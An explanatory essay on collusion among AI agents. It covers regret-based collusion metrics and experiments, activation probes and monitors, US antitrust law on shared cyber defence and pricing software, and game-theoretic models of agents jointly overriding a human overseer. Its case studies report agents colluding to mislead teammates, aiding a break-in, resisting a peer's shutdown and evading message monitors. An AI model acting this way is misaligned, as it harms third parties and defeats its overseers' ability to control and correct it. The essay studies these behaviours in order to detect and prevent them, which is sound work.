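The framework treats a team's work as a set of choices. Each agent i chooses an action, such as which software task to take, and all the choices together form an assignment, x. The function Fₙ gives the score of an assignment under the goal that the designer set. It is the sum of the rewards, rᵢ(x), that the environment credits to each agent. A coalition, S, is some subset of the team. For a number Δ greater than zero, the coalition is "Δ-collusive" if

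Fₙ(x\*) − Fₙ(x̃ₛ ⊕ x̄₋ₛ) ≥ Δ.

Here x\* is the best assignment, x̃ₛ is what the coalition chose, x̄₋ₛ is what the other agents choose when they behave normally, and ⊕ joins the two sets of choices. The left side is the team's overall regret. The best assignment may be unknown in a real workplace, so x\* can also stand for what the same team produces when no one colludes.

The payoff definition by Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, requires the colluders to gain. This one only requires the team to lose. To see who gained, the framework also calculates a regret for each agent:

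δᵢ = the most that agent i could have earned by changing only its own choice − what it did earn.

Coalition advantage is the average δ outside the coalition minus the average δ inside it. A positive figure means the coalition's members came closer to their best available reward than their teammates did.

### Four agents that should score 100

Suppose a team of four agents, A, B, C and D, could score 100, with 25 credited to each. A and B privately agree to take the most rewarding tasks and persuade C and D to take unsuitable ones.

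| Agent | Reward in the best assignment | Actual reward | Best reward from changing only its own choice | Individual regret (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| B | 25 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| C | 25 | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| D | 25 | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Team | 100 | 80 | | |

The overall regret is 100 − 80 = 20, or 20 per cent of the possible score, so the coalition is Δ-collusive for any Δ up to 20. Its advantage is 8 − 0 = 8.

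Now suppose that A and B never made a plan. All four agents worked from an out-of-date list of how long each task takes, and the errors happened to send A and B to the good tasks and the others to the bad ones. Every number in the table stays the same. Regret measures how much the team lost, and a mistake can cause the same loss as collusion.

Comparing many runs with and without a private channel between agents A and B helps separate the channel's effect from other causes of lost points. If the team averages 80 out of 100 with the channel and 82 without it, the channel accounts for only 2 of the 20 lost points. An auditor who looked at a single bad result could mistakenly blame A and B for the whole loss.

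Coalition advantage can also fail to detect real collusion. If C and D had already done as well as they could with the tasks left to them, their individual regrets would be zero. The advantage would then be zero too, even though A and B would each still have taken 3 points more than the best assignment gave them.

### Nineteen models and a private channel

The researchers built two environments, Jira and Hospital, and took a third, Meeting, from earlier work. In Jira, agents with different skills and free hours divide up software tasks such as writing, testing and reviewing code. In Hospital, department agents schedule patients over a week while a provisioner agent moves scarce supplies between departments. In Meeting, agents arrange a calendar. The agents discuss their options before acting.

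The main comparison used Jira, with six agents to a team and 19 models. In the control condition, the agents had only a public channel. In the unprompted condition, two agents chosen at random also had a private channel, with no hint that they should collude. In the prompted condition, the two agents with the private channel also received an instruction that began "You are part of a secret coalition" and told them to maximise the coalition's joint reward.

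*Colosseum* defines collusion as unprompted when the private channel alone makes the pair's conduct more collusive than in the control runs. It measures conduct both by coalition advantage and by having another language model score the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

| Change from the control condition | Private channel only | Private channel and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
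| Message score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The rise in 11 models is weak evidence of unprompted collusion. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to move up or down, 11 or more would rise about one time in three. On average, the private channel raised the message score by 0.51, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.35 to 0.71. It raised coalition advantage by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero. The researchers therefore describe unprompted collusion mainly as something agents attempt in conversation.

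Even the rise in message scores calls for some caution, because one of the three scoring guides lists secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, and the researchers had given the two agents a private place to talk. But the scores are not arbitrary. Three people rated 36 of the transcripts, and the scoring model agreed with their consensus about as well as one person agreed with the other two.

GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception to the weak result for actions. The private channel raised its advantage by 2.18, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. The researchers call this exploratory because they extended the test from ten runs to 50 after seeing the model's large early advantage. A private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to coordinate, whether or not they want to exclude anyone. Giving another pair an extra public channel would show how much of the gain comes from privacy.

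Larger models tended to collude less in their actions when unprompted, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a low coalition advantage in all three environments, even with the prompt. Models whose talk became more collusive did not gain more. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the two changes was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### How often agents carry out a plan

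In one unprompted run, an agent called Zelda privately told its partner that it would publicly claim a programming task so that a teammate would switch to testing. "Our strategy is working perfectly," it wrote. Zelda ran on Kimi K2 Instruct, and coalitions of that model often planned like this without gaining much, which *Colosseum* calls "collusion on paper".

The researchers checked whether teammates had taken the good tasks before the colluders could. Letting the colluders choose first made little difference, and they passed over better tasks that were available. They seem to have been poor at colluding rather than unlucky. Instructions to deceive and manipulate did not help either, and Kimi K2 Instruct gained more from the plain instruction to maximise the coalition's reward.

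An early comparison of six models also found the reverse pattern, in which coalitions of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents and of GPT-4.1-mini agents gained an advantage although their messages looked innocent. The researchers called this hidden collusion, a term that may overstate what the Gemini agents did. In a published transcript, they just announce the tasks that suit them and confirm that nobody else wants those tasks. With ten runs per model, two agents can also come out ahead by luck.

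*Colosseum* doesn't give an overall rate for how often agents that planned to collude went on to do so. The closest figures come from *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), which tested committees of three to eight agents running on the open model Qwen3-14B. Each committee voted between a fair option and a worse one that the colluders secretly favored. When the researchers instructed agents to collude, every colluder voted for the worse option in 412 of 1,000 attempts. This is a strict standard, because an attempt failed if even one colluder voted differently.

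In other committees, the agents received the same request but could decide for themselves. Of these, 1,802 either agreed to the plan in private or voted for the worse option, and 674 did both. At least 37 per cent of those that agreed therefore went through with it:

674 ÷ 1,802 ≈ 0.37.

The true rate is higher if some of the 1,802 voted for the worse option without having agreed to anything. Either way, an auditor who counts every private agreement as completed collusion will overstate the harm.

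Agents can also collude without discussing it. Rose and colleagues tested their detectors in a setting where nobody had told the agents to collude, and the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Luo and colleagues traced the one collusive episode left after their training to an agent's private reflection. The agent had considered whether to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine", and in the next episode it did. A monitor that read only the agents' messages would not have seen the agent change its mind.

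### Persuasion, networks and the coalition's aim

A coalition that wants the best tasks has to keep its other teammates away from them. The researchers gave colluders in Jira one of three tactics: presenting a poor choice as helpful advice, claiming to be the organiser, or offering a supposed favour and asking for one in return. An early version of the study reports that persuasion significantly benefited colluders in most networks, but in its results table, which covers three models, three tactics and three networks, persuasion lowered the coalition's average regret in only 13 of 27 combinations.

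The network seems to have mattered more than the tactic. Persuasion helped in 7 of 9 combinations when the agents were linked through one central agent, but in only 6 of 18 in the other two networks, where more of them could talk directly. Teammates who can check with each other may be harder to mislead, but each average comes from only five runs, so the evidence is weak. The bolder tactics sometimes backfired because both colluders went for the same task and obstructed each other.

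In Meeting, several agents repeated a false claim that one colleague was away all week. Belief in the claim grew roughly in line with the number of agents repeating it, but the team's score changed much less. An auditor who watched only overall regret could easily miss that everyone had stopped inviting that colleague. When the researchers gave agents a tamper-proof record of the colleague's real availability, acceptance of the claim fell from 8 cases in 40 to none.

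What the coalition wants also affects which measure can detect it. *Colosseum* describes a colluder as acting to maximise a mixture of two goals,

(1 − λ)Fₙ + λF_c,

where F_c is the coalition's hidden goal and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives that goal. In the example of four agents, A and B together earn 56 by colluding and 50 by cooperating, while the team earns 80 or 100. Colluding is worthwhile to them only if 6λ > 20(1 − λ), which means that λ must exceed about 0.77. A pair that cared equally about both goals would leave the team's score alone and look for a cheaper way to gain.

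In the Hospital experiments, some coalitions were instructed to benefit themselves without visibly hurting the team, some to benefit themselves no matter the harm, and some to damage the team even if they harmed themselves. Coalitions that included the provisioner achieved their aims with every model tested, because the provisioner controlled supplies that everyone needed. Coalitions of ordinary departments often failed.

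When a coalition that included the provisioner tried to gain quietly, overall regret stayed at its normal level. By the formal definition it had hardly colluded, and only its advantage revealed the collusion. Coalitions that harmed both the hospital and themselves raised overall regret without gaining an advantage. An auditor therefore needs to measure both regret and advantage.

### A pause to deal with an attack

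Suppose A and B find malicious code in the team's shared files and privately agree to stop their own tasks and remove it. C and D still earn 25 each, but A and B earn only 15 each, so the team again scores 80. Overall regret is 20, the same as when A and B grabbed the best tasks.

Coalition advantage distinguishes the two cases. If A and B could each have earned 25 by continuing their tasks, their individual regret is 10 and their advantage is 0 − 10 = −10, so they did not act for their own reward. But a pair that sabotaged the team at its own expense would have the same figures.

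The remedy is to include safety in the objective. *Colosseum* already does this for privacy. If agents leak calendar information while arranging a perfectly good meeting, the framework subtracts a penalty from the score. The same method works for an attack:

Fₙ = task score − ρh,

where h is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it does not, and ρ is how many points a successful attack costs. Let ρ be 50. Ignoring the malicious code now gives 100 − 50 = 50, and removing it gives 80. Removing it is the best choice, so A and B have an overall regret of zero. Agents that kept working would have a regret of 30.

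The pause is justified whenever a successful attack would do more harm than losing the 20 points of work. A company can often judge this even if it can't estimate the harm from a break-in precisely, so an auditor doesn't need an exact value for ρ.

False alarms are harder to judge. Suppose A and B had good reason to put the chance of a real attack at 60 per cent. Carrying on would score 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 70 on average, so pausing, which scores 80, was right. If the code then turns out to be harmless, the audit will show a regret of 20, because the team would have scored 100 without the pause. To be fair to the defenders, an auditor has to calculate regret from what they could have known when they decided.

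Monitoring the private channel has a similar problem. In 40 paired Jira runs with GPT-5.4-mini, a monitor read the private messages of agents that had been prompted to collude and posted any suspicious coordination on the public board. Coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. But the monitor was instructed to flag any private agreement about who would take or avoid which task, whatever the effect on others. It would probably flag A and B for agreeing to leave an infected file alone. If the attacker could read the board, the notice would reveal their plan.

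Looking inside the models does not automatically solve this. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt a published detector that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it works. The detector flagged 88 per cent of colluders, but also 85 per cent of agents that had received the same instruction and refused it, and 76 per cent of agents that were coordinating privately for an honest reason. It flagged only 19 per cent of agents with no special instruction. It had mostly learned to recognise that an agent had received a secret briefing, and defenders may have received one too.

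They then trained a detector on agents that had all received the same request and chosen freely whether to join. It caught only 45 per cent of attempts, with one false alarm per hundred groups that were not colluding. This result is more useful evidence about the agents' decisions.

### When the objective is unknown or wrong

Adding a penalty for attacks works only if the auditor knows which harms to count. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) studied coding agents that each owned some files and had to request changes to other files through a reviewer. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents often made the changes for each other, which their permissions allowed because each agent could edit the files it owned. These favours occurred in 58.8 per cent of runs on the researchers' own benchmark, although no shared reward encouraged the agents to help.

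Some tasks contained a trap, in which an obvious way of helping would break something for an absent team. A safe way to help always existed, but 43.7 per cent of the favours completed on these tasks harmed the absent team. A score that covered only the two agents would have risen despite this harm. Choudhury and colleagues therefore score each affected party separately and count harm whenever a change leaves anyone other than its intended beneficiary worse off.

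This improves auditing, though the auditor still has to know who might be affected. It also suggests a less drastic rule than banning all unreviewed help. An agent could change files outside its own task if a reliable check showed that no other party would lose. Under this rule, it could remove malicious code from a file that a colleague needs while the reviewer is offline. The researchers did not test this rule, and a check that reliable may not exist.

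The attack on Hugging Face shows how misleading a team's own score can be. Rose and colleagues point out that the collusion left no agent worse off. Comparing agents inside the coalition with those outside it would not reveal the harm, because the victim was another company. OpenAI's test score did not account for that company's servers either.

A mistaken objective can even make obedient agents look collusive. In Cahyono's verification game, breaking the rule usually earned more than following it. If an auditor used the reward as the objective, agents that obeyed would show large regret, while agents that colluded would show little or none. Cahyono avoids this by counting joint breaches of the stated rule. By that measure, Shi and colleagues found collusion in 94 per cent of runs across ten models in an earlier study of the same game. However, counting breaches requires a clear written rule,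 and agents can harm someone without breaking one.

The same problem arises when nobody knows the best result and the auditor uses past performance instead. If A and B were already colluding during the runs that set the standard, the standard will be about 80, and the auditor will measure almost no regret from their later collusion. To find out what the team could achieve, the auditor would have to separate the pair or replace them with other agents.

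In the Jira experiments, the researchers also knew which two agents shared the private channel. An auditor who suspects a team of six without knowing whom to suspect has 57 possible groups of two or more to consider:

2⁶ − 6 − 1 = 57.

If each innocent group had a 5 per cent chance of looking guilty by luck, about three would. A high coalition advantage for one pair is therefore much weaker evidence of collusion if the auditor found that pair by searching all the groups.

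Finally, the assigned goal may itself be harmful. *Colosseum* acknowledges that people might want agents to sabotage an unethical task together. If two agents on OpenAI's message board had quietly sabotaged the attack on Hugging Face, an audit based on the board's goal would have counted them as colluders.

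## How competition law separates shared cyber defence from cartels

An auditor who measures regret has to know what a team should have achieved. US competition law, or antitrust law, mostly depends on more practical questions about rival companies: what they told each other, why, and whether they agreed on anything. For example, the same phishing gang may target two competing banks. If one warns the other, both banks' customers are safer, but the staff who exchange warnings could use the same mailing list to agree on what to charge for loans.

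### What rivals may tell each other

Some companies used to keep warnings to themselves because their lawyers had told them that exchanging information with a competitor might break antitrust law. In April 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, tried to remove that fear with their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. They wrote that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

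The statement covers incident reports and three kinds of technical data. An indicator is a trace of an attack, such as a harmful web address, a sender's email address or a file's hash (a short code computed from its contents). A threat signature usually combines several indicators into a pattern that security software can search for. An alert gives prompt notice of a threat. The agencies note that companies can share such data from person to person or automatically.

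A bank that learns which internet address is flooding a competitor's website can block that address, but the knowledge does not help it raise its fees. If it learns a competitor's planned price, it can work out how much it can charge without losing customers. Current prices also help a cartel notice cheating quickly. The agencies therefore worry more about current and future business information than about old figures, whereas the most recent information about attacks is the most useful to share.

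The agencies judge an exchange by its purpose, the nature of the information and the likely effect on competition. This is a form of the rule of reason, which compares competition under an agreement with competition without it. The statement's account of the rule is based on guidelines that the agencies withdrew in December 2024, but the rule itself comes from the courts.

The statement's main example is a plan that the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit, submitted to the Justice Department in 2000. Energy companies would exchange security practices and known weaknesses, and later perhaps live data about attacks. They would discuss only security, not equipment prices, and would not recommend a vendor. The department replied that it did not intend to challenge the plan. Any company can ask for such a "business review" before it starts an exchange.

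Security staff have good reason to warn each other about an unsafe product, even though the ban on recommending vendors helps protect suppliers, which may not survive if every company in an industry agrees to drop them. In a 1998 letter about the Year 2000 computer bug, the department said it would be concerned if companies used a repair programme as a pretext for exchanging prices or agreeing to avoid certain suppliers. The 2014 statement also warns that antitrust problems could arise if an exchange is a cover for fixing prices.

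The statement helped less than companies had hoped. The law firm Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) pointed out that the policy statement provides no safe harbour, which would guarantee that conduct within set limits is lawful. The policy statement describes how the two agencies would use their judgment, and a private plaintiff could still sue.

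### The 2015 exemption and its expiry dates

Congress gave firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, private companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging threat indicators or defensive measures, or by helping each other prevent, investigate or limit an attack. They must act for a cybersecurity purpose, which the House Intelligence Committee described broadly as protecting information and information systems.

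Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* (2019), the Act does not permit companies to fix prices, divide or monopolise a market, boycott, or exchange prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition. A company may tell its rivals that a supplier's software contains malicious code, but the Act does not permit them to organise a boycott of the supplier in response.

The exemption does not expressly require a warning to be correct. A company that raises a false alarm in good faith still has a cybersecurity purpose, but one that invents a threat to damage a competitor does not. The Act also requires companies to remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. That rule would not have stopped Ash's false alarm about Haman Harasha, because the alarm presented the named person as the threat.

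The Act allows a company to run defensive measures on its own systems, but requires written consent to run them on someone else's. Sharing a warning gives a company no right to receive one in return, so a group that wants to exclude free-riders has to make its own arrangements.

As of early December 2026, the Act is in force only until 11 December. It first expired on 30 September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, reported that Congress revived it on 12 November until 30 January 2026. According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, a second renewal, signed on 3 February, was retroactive to the original expiry date and lasted until 30 September 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported that a stopgap funding bill then extended the Act to 11 December.

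Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that the House version of the annual defence bill, but not the Senate version, would renew the Act for ten years. Senator Rand Paul wants any long renewal to include limits on the federal cybersecurity agency, whose past work he considers a threat to free speech. Thirty-five business groups argued in a letter that renewal had become more urgent because AI systems can find and exploit weaknesses at machine speed.

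If the Act lapses again, the U.S. Code will still protect exchanges that took place before the lapse. For later exchanges, companies would lose the exemption and have to rely on the reasoning of the 2014 statement.

### Why matching prices are usually lawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, as reprinted in Collins's *Antitrust Law*, forbids every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. All three terms involve an agreement between separate parties. The agreement does not have to be written or spoken. A court can infer it from circumstances, but the evidence must point to more than separate decisions that happened to match.

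In the baby food case, which a federal appeals court decided in the 1990s, the plaintiffs had evidence of parallel prices, occasional exchanges of price information between junior employees, and suggestive boasts in company documents. According to a review published by the ACC, an association of company lawyers, this evidence was not enough for a trial because it was equally consistent with companies following the industry's price leader.

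The rule has a practical basis. A petrol station owner who sees the station across the road raise its price cannot forget the new price. If the law banned matching it, the owner would be unsure what to charge, and a judge would have to decide.

This leaves a gap for software. Calvano's Q-learning agents and Fish's GPT-4 agents kept prices high without exchanging messages, so a court would probably find no agreement. Economists find the agents' response to a forced price cut persuasive evidence of collusion, but a court would see only one seller reacting to another's prices, which is lawful.

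The gap mattered less when people set prices, because several sellers usually struggled to keep prices high without talking, and talking left evidence. If Anthropic's pricing agents had worked for real companies, a court could have treated the agents' private messages about price floors as evidence of an agreement between those companies. When the agents matched prices using only public listings, customers might have paid just as much but would have had a much weaker legal claim.

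### Pricing software in the courts

The recent cases mostly concern a different arrangement, in which competitors use the same vendor's software. Several Las Vegas hotels licensed pricing software from Cendyn, and guests accused them of fixing room prices. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the claim. Judge Bea (2025) wrote for the court in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* that buying the same software independently did not violate Section 1. Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants* stresses that the software's recommendations were not binding and that the guests did not allege that it used competitors' sensitive data.

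On 29 July 2026 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, revived a similar lawsuit against six Atlantic City casino-hotels that used the same vendor. The court found it plausible that the casinos had shared non-public price information through the program and had acted in ways they probably would not have otherwise, according to Mealey's *3rd Circuit Reinstates Atlantic City Hotel AI Pricing Suit* (2026). Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) argue that the two courts may now conflict. The Supreme Court had declined to review the Las Vegas case earlier in the year.

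The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the two lawsuits made different claims about data. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the Third Circuit did not declare the software unlawful. In the firm's reading, the risk rises when a vendor acts as a shared pricing agent, uses competitors' current non-public data, and has clients who follow its recommendations instead of judging them independently. Kully and Kadoura (2026), in *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners*, also see courts coming to focus on whether confidential data is pooled. In a California case, the software company Yardi won because its program did not mix its clients' confidential data. Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* points out that courts have not settled whether a plaintiff can allege a conspiracy just by showing that each user knew others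 were using the same algorithm.

The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and they settled in 2025. According to Mondaq, the resulting judgment restricts information sharing, puts the company under a monitor for three years, and opens its records to government inspection.

States have gone further. California passed a law in 2025 to make clear that algorithmic collusion is illegal there, according to *Ruling on Atlantic City Casino Pricing Algorithm is a Warning Shot* by Economic Liberties, an advocacy group that favours tougher enforcement. New York restricted the use of algorithms to set rents, but a federal court has blocked part of that law on constitutional grounds, as PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* reported in November 2026.

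None of these cases settles what happens when each seller runs its own agent and no vendor pools their data. Two shops that separately use the same public language model look more like the Las Vegas hotels than the Atlantic City ones, unless the model's provider uses one shop's confidential data to advise the other.

### Which legal lines could apply to agents

Cartel law often won't apply to a group of agents, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires separate parties. In *Copperweld* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire under Section 1. The agents on the message board all worked for OpenAI, so Section 1 probably wouldn't cover their plans, although other laws might. Overseers can still use some of the law's distinctions.

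Competition law's distinction between types of information is the easiest to apply to AI agents. Companies could connect their agents through a gateway that accepts file hashes, web addresses and other indicators of an attack but rejects free text and prices. Two agents might still hide a price in a made-up hash, since a hash looks like a random string of characters. The gateway could make this harder by requiring the suspicious file and computing the hash itself.

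However, the list of information that is dangerous to share has to suit the setting. Hotels can share technical data fairly safely because competition law is meant to stop them colluding on room prices. On OpenAI's message board, the damage came from technical data, such as stolen credentials and ways into Hugging Face's servers.

The law also distinguishes between sharing a warning and agreeing on a response. Doug warned Mira, and Mira adopted a stricter rule for itself. In the invented company, the payroll agent offered to block the sender if the other two did. That conditional promise is much closer to an agreement. An overseer could let agents exchange warnings freely but require a person to approve any joint block. Letting each agent decide separately would be a weaker safeguard than it is among companies, because copies of one model may all make the same decision.

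Purpose is harder to apply as a test for AI agents. Courts infer it from documents and conduct, and overseers can read an agent's written reasoning, but that reasoning may omit what influenced the agent. Checking whether a message would help its recipient stop an attack is more reliable. Even a perfect purpose test would clear mail agents that honestly mistook the auditor for a fraudster, just as the 2015 Act protects an honest false alarm.

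Agents could be required to be more open with an authority than companies are. Business reviews are voluntary, and the 2015 Act does not require companies to tell the government what they share. RealPage accepted a monitor only after the government had sued it. Agents' messages are easy to record, so a principal could insist on seeing all of them and review any common rule before the agents adopt it.

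Punishment depends much more on people. A Section 1 violation is a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for an individual, who can also go to prison. The Justice Department offers leniency to the first company that confesses to a cartel, which gives every member a reason to inform on the others. An agent has no money or freedom of its own to lose, and it has no reason to confess unless someone has trained or instructed it to.

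The penalties therefore have to fall on the companies that deploy agents. A company that must answer for any agreement its agent makes has good reason to read the agent's messages. But if agents collude without exchanging messages, there may be no agreement to answer for, and the company may have asked its agent only to maximise profit. Lawmakers could instead require companies to test pricing agents in a simulated market before using them, with a forced price cut to see whether the agents punish it. This rule would not depend on intent, but an agent that passed the test might still collude in a real market.

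## Telling protective coordination from collusion

Competition law mostly covers agreements between separate companies, but many groups of agents work for a single company, and some coordinate without an agreement. Five questions apply to every group. What is the group defending against? Who is worse off because of the coordination? Can the principals see it? Do warnings reach a person? Does the group stop when told to?

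In the table, "unknown" means that the published accounts do not answer the question.

| Case | Defending against | Who bears the cost | Can principals see it? | Do warnings reach a person? | Does it stop when told to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doug and Mira's warning | A stranger's requests for files | The stranger, who had no claim to the files | Yes, on their owner's server | Mira asked their owner; no answer on record | Unknown |
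| False accusation on Microsoft's platform | An invented threat | The accused agent and possibly its principal | Public forum; unknown whether principals read it | Unknown | Unknown |
| Truce over a shared codebase | Sabotage by the other agents | Users whose chosen language lost | Often, through notes in the project's files | In many runs, agents asked for a human | Unknown |
| Peer-preservation | A peer's shutdown | The company that wanted the shutdown | Often not, though Claude Haiku 4.5 objected openly | Claude Haiku told the user; covert models did not | Unknown, but the behaviour itself defeats a shutdown |
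| OpenAI's message board | Disqualification, resets, impostors | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Staff found an earlier board but let the test continue | No | Unknown |
| Pricing agents with no private channel | A price war | Customers | They can see prices but no agreement | No warnings to pass on | Mostly unknown; a written ban did not reliably help in one test |
| Agents in *Colosseum* told to form a coalition | Nothing; they wanted better tasks | Teammates | Researchers could read the private channel | No warnings to pass on | Unknown |

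The last column is almost empty because the accounts hardly ever describe anyone ordering a whole group to stop.

### What each question misses

Agents can face a real threat and still not be justified in defending themselves against it. OpenAI's agents did lose work to resets, and impostors could have misled them. A useful test is whether the threat would remain if the agents did only what their principals wanted. The stranger would still have asked Doug and Mira for files, but agents that took ExploitGym honestly would not have feared disqualification. The test does not help with honest mistakes, however. The three mail agents had good reason to guard against phishing, and they could still have blocked an auditor.

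Every defence deprives someone of something, if only the attacker, so an overseer also has to ask whether the loser was entitled to what they lost. The stranger had no right to the files, but the users in Anthropic's experiment were entitled to the program they had asked for. An auditor who looked only at the damage would also clear agents whose plots failed. Coalitions of Kimi K2 Instruct agents planned to mislead their teammates but often gained almost nothing.

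Openness is decent evidence of good faith, but open groups can still be wrong. If a thief had really taken over Andy's accounts, Doug and Mira would have shut out their real owner on a server where the thief could read every message. The agents that settled their conflict with a tournament could also have explained it fully in the project's files, and two of the three users would still have lost. Peer-preservation is a different problem because a single model can do it without communicating with anyone. Overseers won't find it by reading messages and have to check the grades and the servers instead.

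Telling a person helps only if it is the right person and they act on it. Ash's false alarm reached people within minutes. OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the first message board and advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents may also have to choose whom to tell. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the user may all have a claim on an agent's behaviour, and that their interests can conflict. If someone in accounts was behind the irregular payments, the mail agents needed to ask the board about the auditor, because a colleague in accounts might have told them to keep the block.

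Stopping on command is good only if the command comes from someone entitled to give it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to its legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which obeys anyone, and describes building corrigible agents that aren't submissive as an unsolved problem. A submissive group would be useless as a defence because an attacker could tell it to disband. But a group that rejects every unfamiliar message may also reject one from its real owner.

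The message board gives only a hint of how its agents would have responded to an order. Wijk and colleagues found that when Hugging Face revoked the agents' access on 13 July, one agent considered making a new login token. Another assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait. A third told the board that the route no longer worked. These agents had lost access but had received no instruction from OpenAI, so their reactions do not show whether they would have obeyed one. A researcher could find out by sending the same order to stop from the principal, a peer and an impostor, and comparing how many agents obey each.

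The answers also depend on how much of an episode the overseer examines. When one agent vetoed emailing a dataset's owner, both agents were taking part in a break-in, yet the exchange looks exemplary on its own because the other agent asked first, listened and spared an outsider. An overseer should therefore ask the five questions about the project as well as the single act, and may want to preserve the agents' habit of asking first while ending the project.

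An overseer may not learn until much later whether a threat was real or how much harm the agents' response did, but can arrange in advance for agents to report to a suitable person and obey that person's answer. Suppose the mail agents had told the board about the block at ten o'clock and lifted it when the board told them to. They would still have been wrong about the auditor, but the mistake might have lasted only an hour.

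### Agents that defer alone but not together

A group of agents may not accept correction even if each agent would accept it on its own. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that this can happen without any secret plan or communication.

The starting point is a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a single agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve or block the action. Suppose an action is equally likely to gain 4 or lose 2. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human allows only good actions, waiting is worth 2 on average, because it keeps the gain and avoids the loss. An uncertain agent therefore has a reason to defer to the human.

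The human in the new model sometimes makes mistakes, and a number β sets how often. If the agent's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², it prefers to wait, or is indifferent, exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

An agent that is fairly sure of itself, or doubts the human's judgment, falls outside this range and will not wait.

Agrawal and colleagues then put two agents under one human. The agents choose at the same time and cannot talk. Both receive the same real payoff, but they may hold different beliefs about it, and each knows the other's beliefs. An agent is individually corrigible if waiting is at least as good as its other options when the other agent is off. For the group to be corrigible, both agents waiting must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent would gain by changing only its own choice. There must also be no equilibrium in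 which an agent does better by not waiting.

Let u₁ be the value if only agent 1 acts, u₂ the value if only agent 2 acts, and f the value if both do. Suppose agent 2 acts. Agent 1 gets f by acting too and u₂ by switching off, while waiting lets the human choose between f and u₂. Subtracting u₂ from every option does not change which is best, and it leaves agent 1 facing the single-agent problem again, with u₁ replaced by

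z = f − u₂.

Here z is what agent 1 adds to the result, and agent 1 will wait only if its beliefs about z pass the earlier test. If the two agents' values add up, f = u₁ + u₂ and z = u₁, so an agent that waits when alone also waits when other agents are present. The same cancellation works when agent 2 waits, and it extends to any number of agents. But if one agent's action changes the value of the other's, z also depends on what agent 1 believes about agent 2, and an agent that passes the test alone can fail it when other agents are present.

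In their worked example, one marketing manager oversees two agents that each control an advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, they split the budget and f = 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. All the variances and β are 1. Alone, each agent waits, because 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5. But if agent 2 launches its campaign, z = 0.4(u₁ − u₂), which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. That mean is above the new limit of 0.16, so agent 1 launches too.

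The table gives the payoff that agent 1 expects, followed by the payoff that agent 2 expects.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents are waiting, agent 1 gains slightly by acting, from 0.39 to 0.41. Agent 2 then does better by acting too, so they override the manager, although each would have expected a better result if both had waited. Agent 1 acts in case the manager mistakenly runs only the other campaign, which it expects to lose money, and not to escape oversight.

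An earlier version of the study has an example closer to a shared defence, in which two nations' agents detect a threat to undersea cables. If both wait for approval, each gets a payoff of 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Let q be the chance that the other agent acts. Acting is worth 4 − q and waiting is worth 6 − 4q, so an agent should act only if q is above two thirds. A rumour that the other side is about to act could raise both agents' estimates of q above that threshold.

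Agents that can talk might do better here, because each could promise to wait and neither would gain by breaking the promise. In the advertising example, however, agent 1 would gain by breaking it, so the company would be better off building software that cannot launch a campaign without the manager's approval.

The proof shows that such groups are possible, but not how common they are. Agrawal and colleagues report the effect with several other formulas for combining payoffs. However, they assume agents that calculate expected payoffs from fixed beliefs, and language models may not reason that way. The result also depends on the human overseer being fallible. If the human always chose the best option, neither agent in their formal model would do worse by waiting, so improving human judgment would help, as would improving the agents.

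### What a monitor can learn from messages

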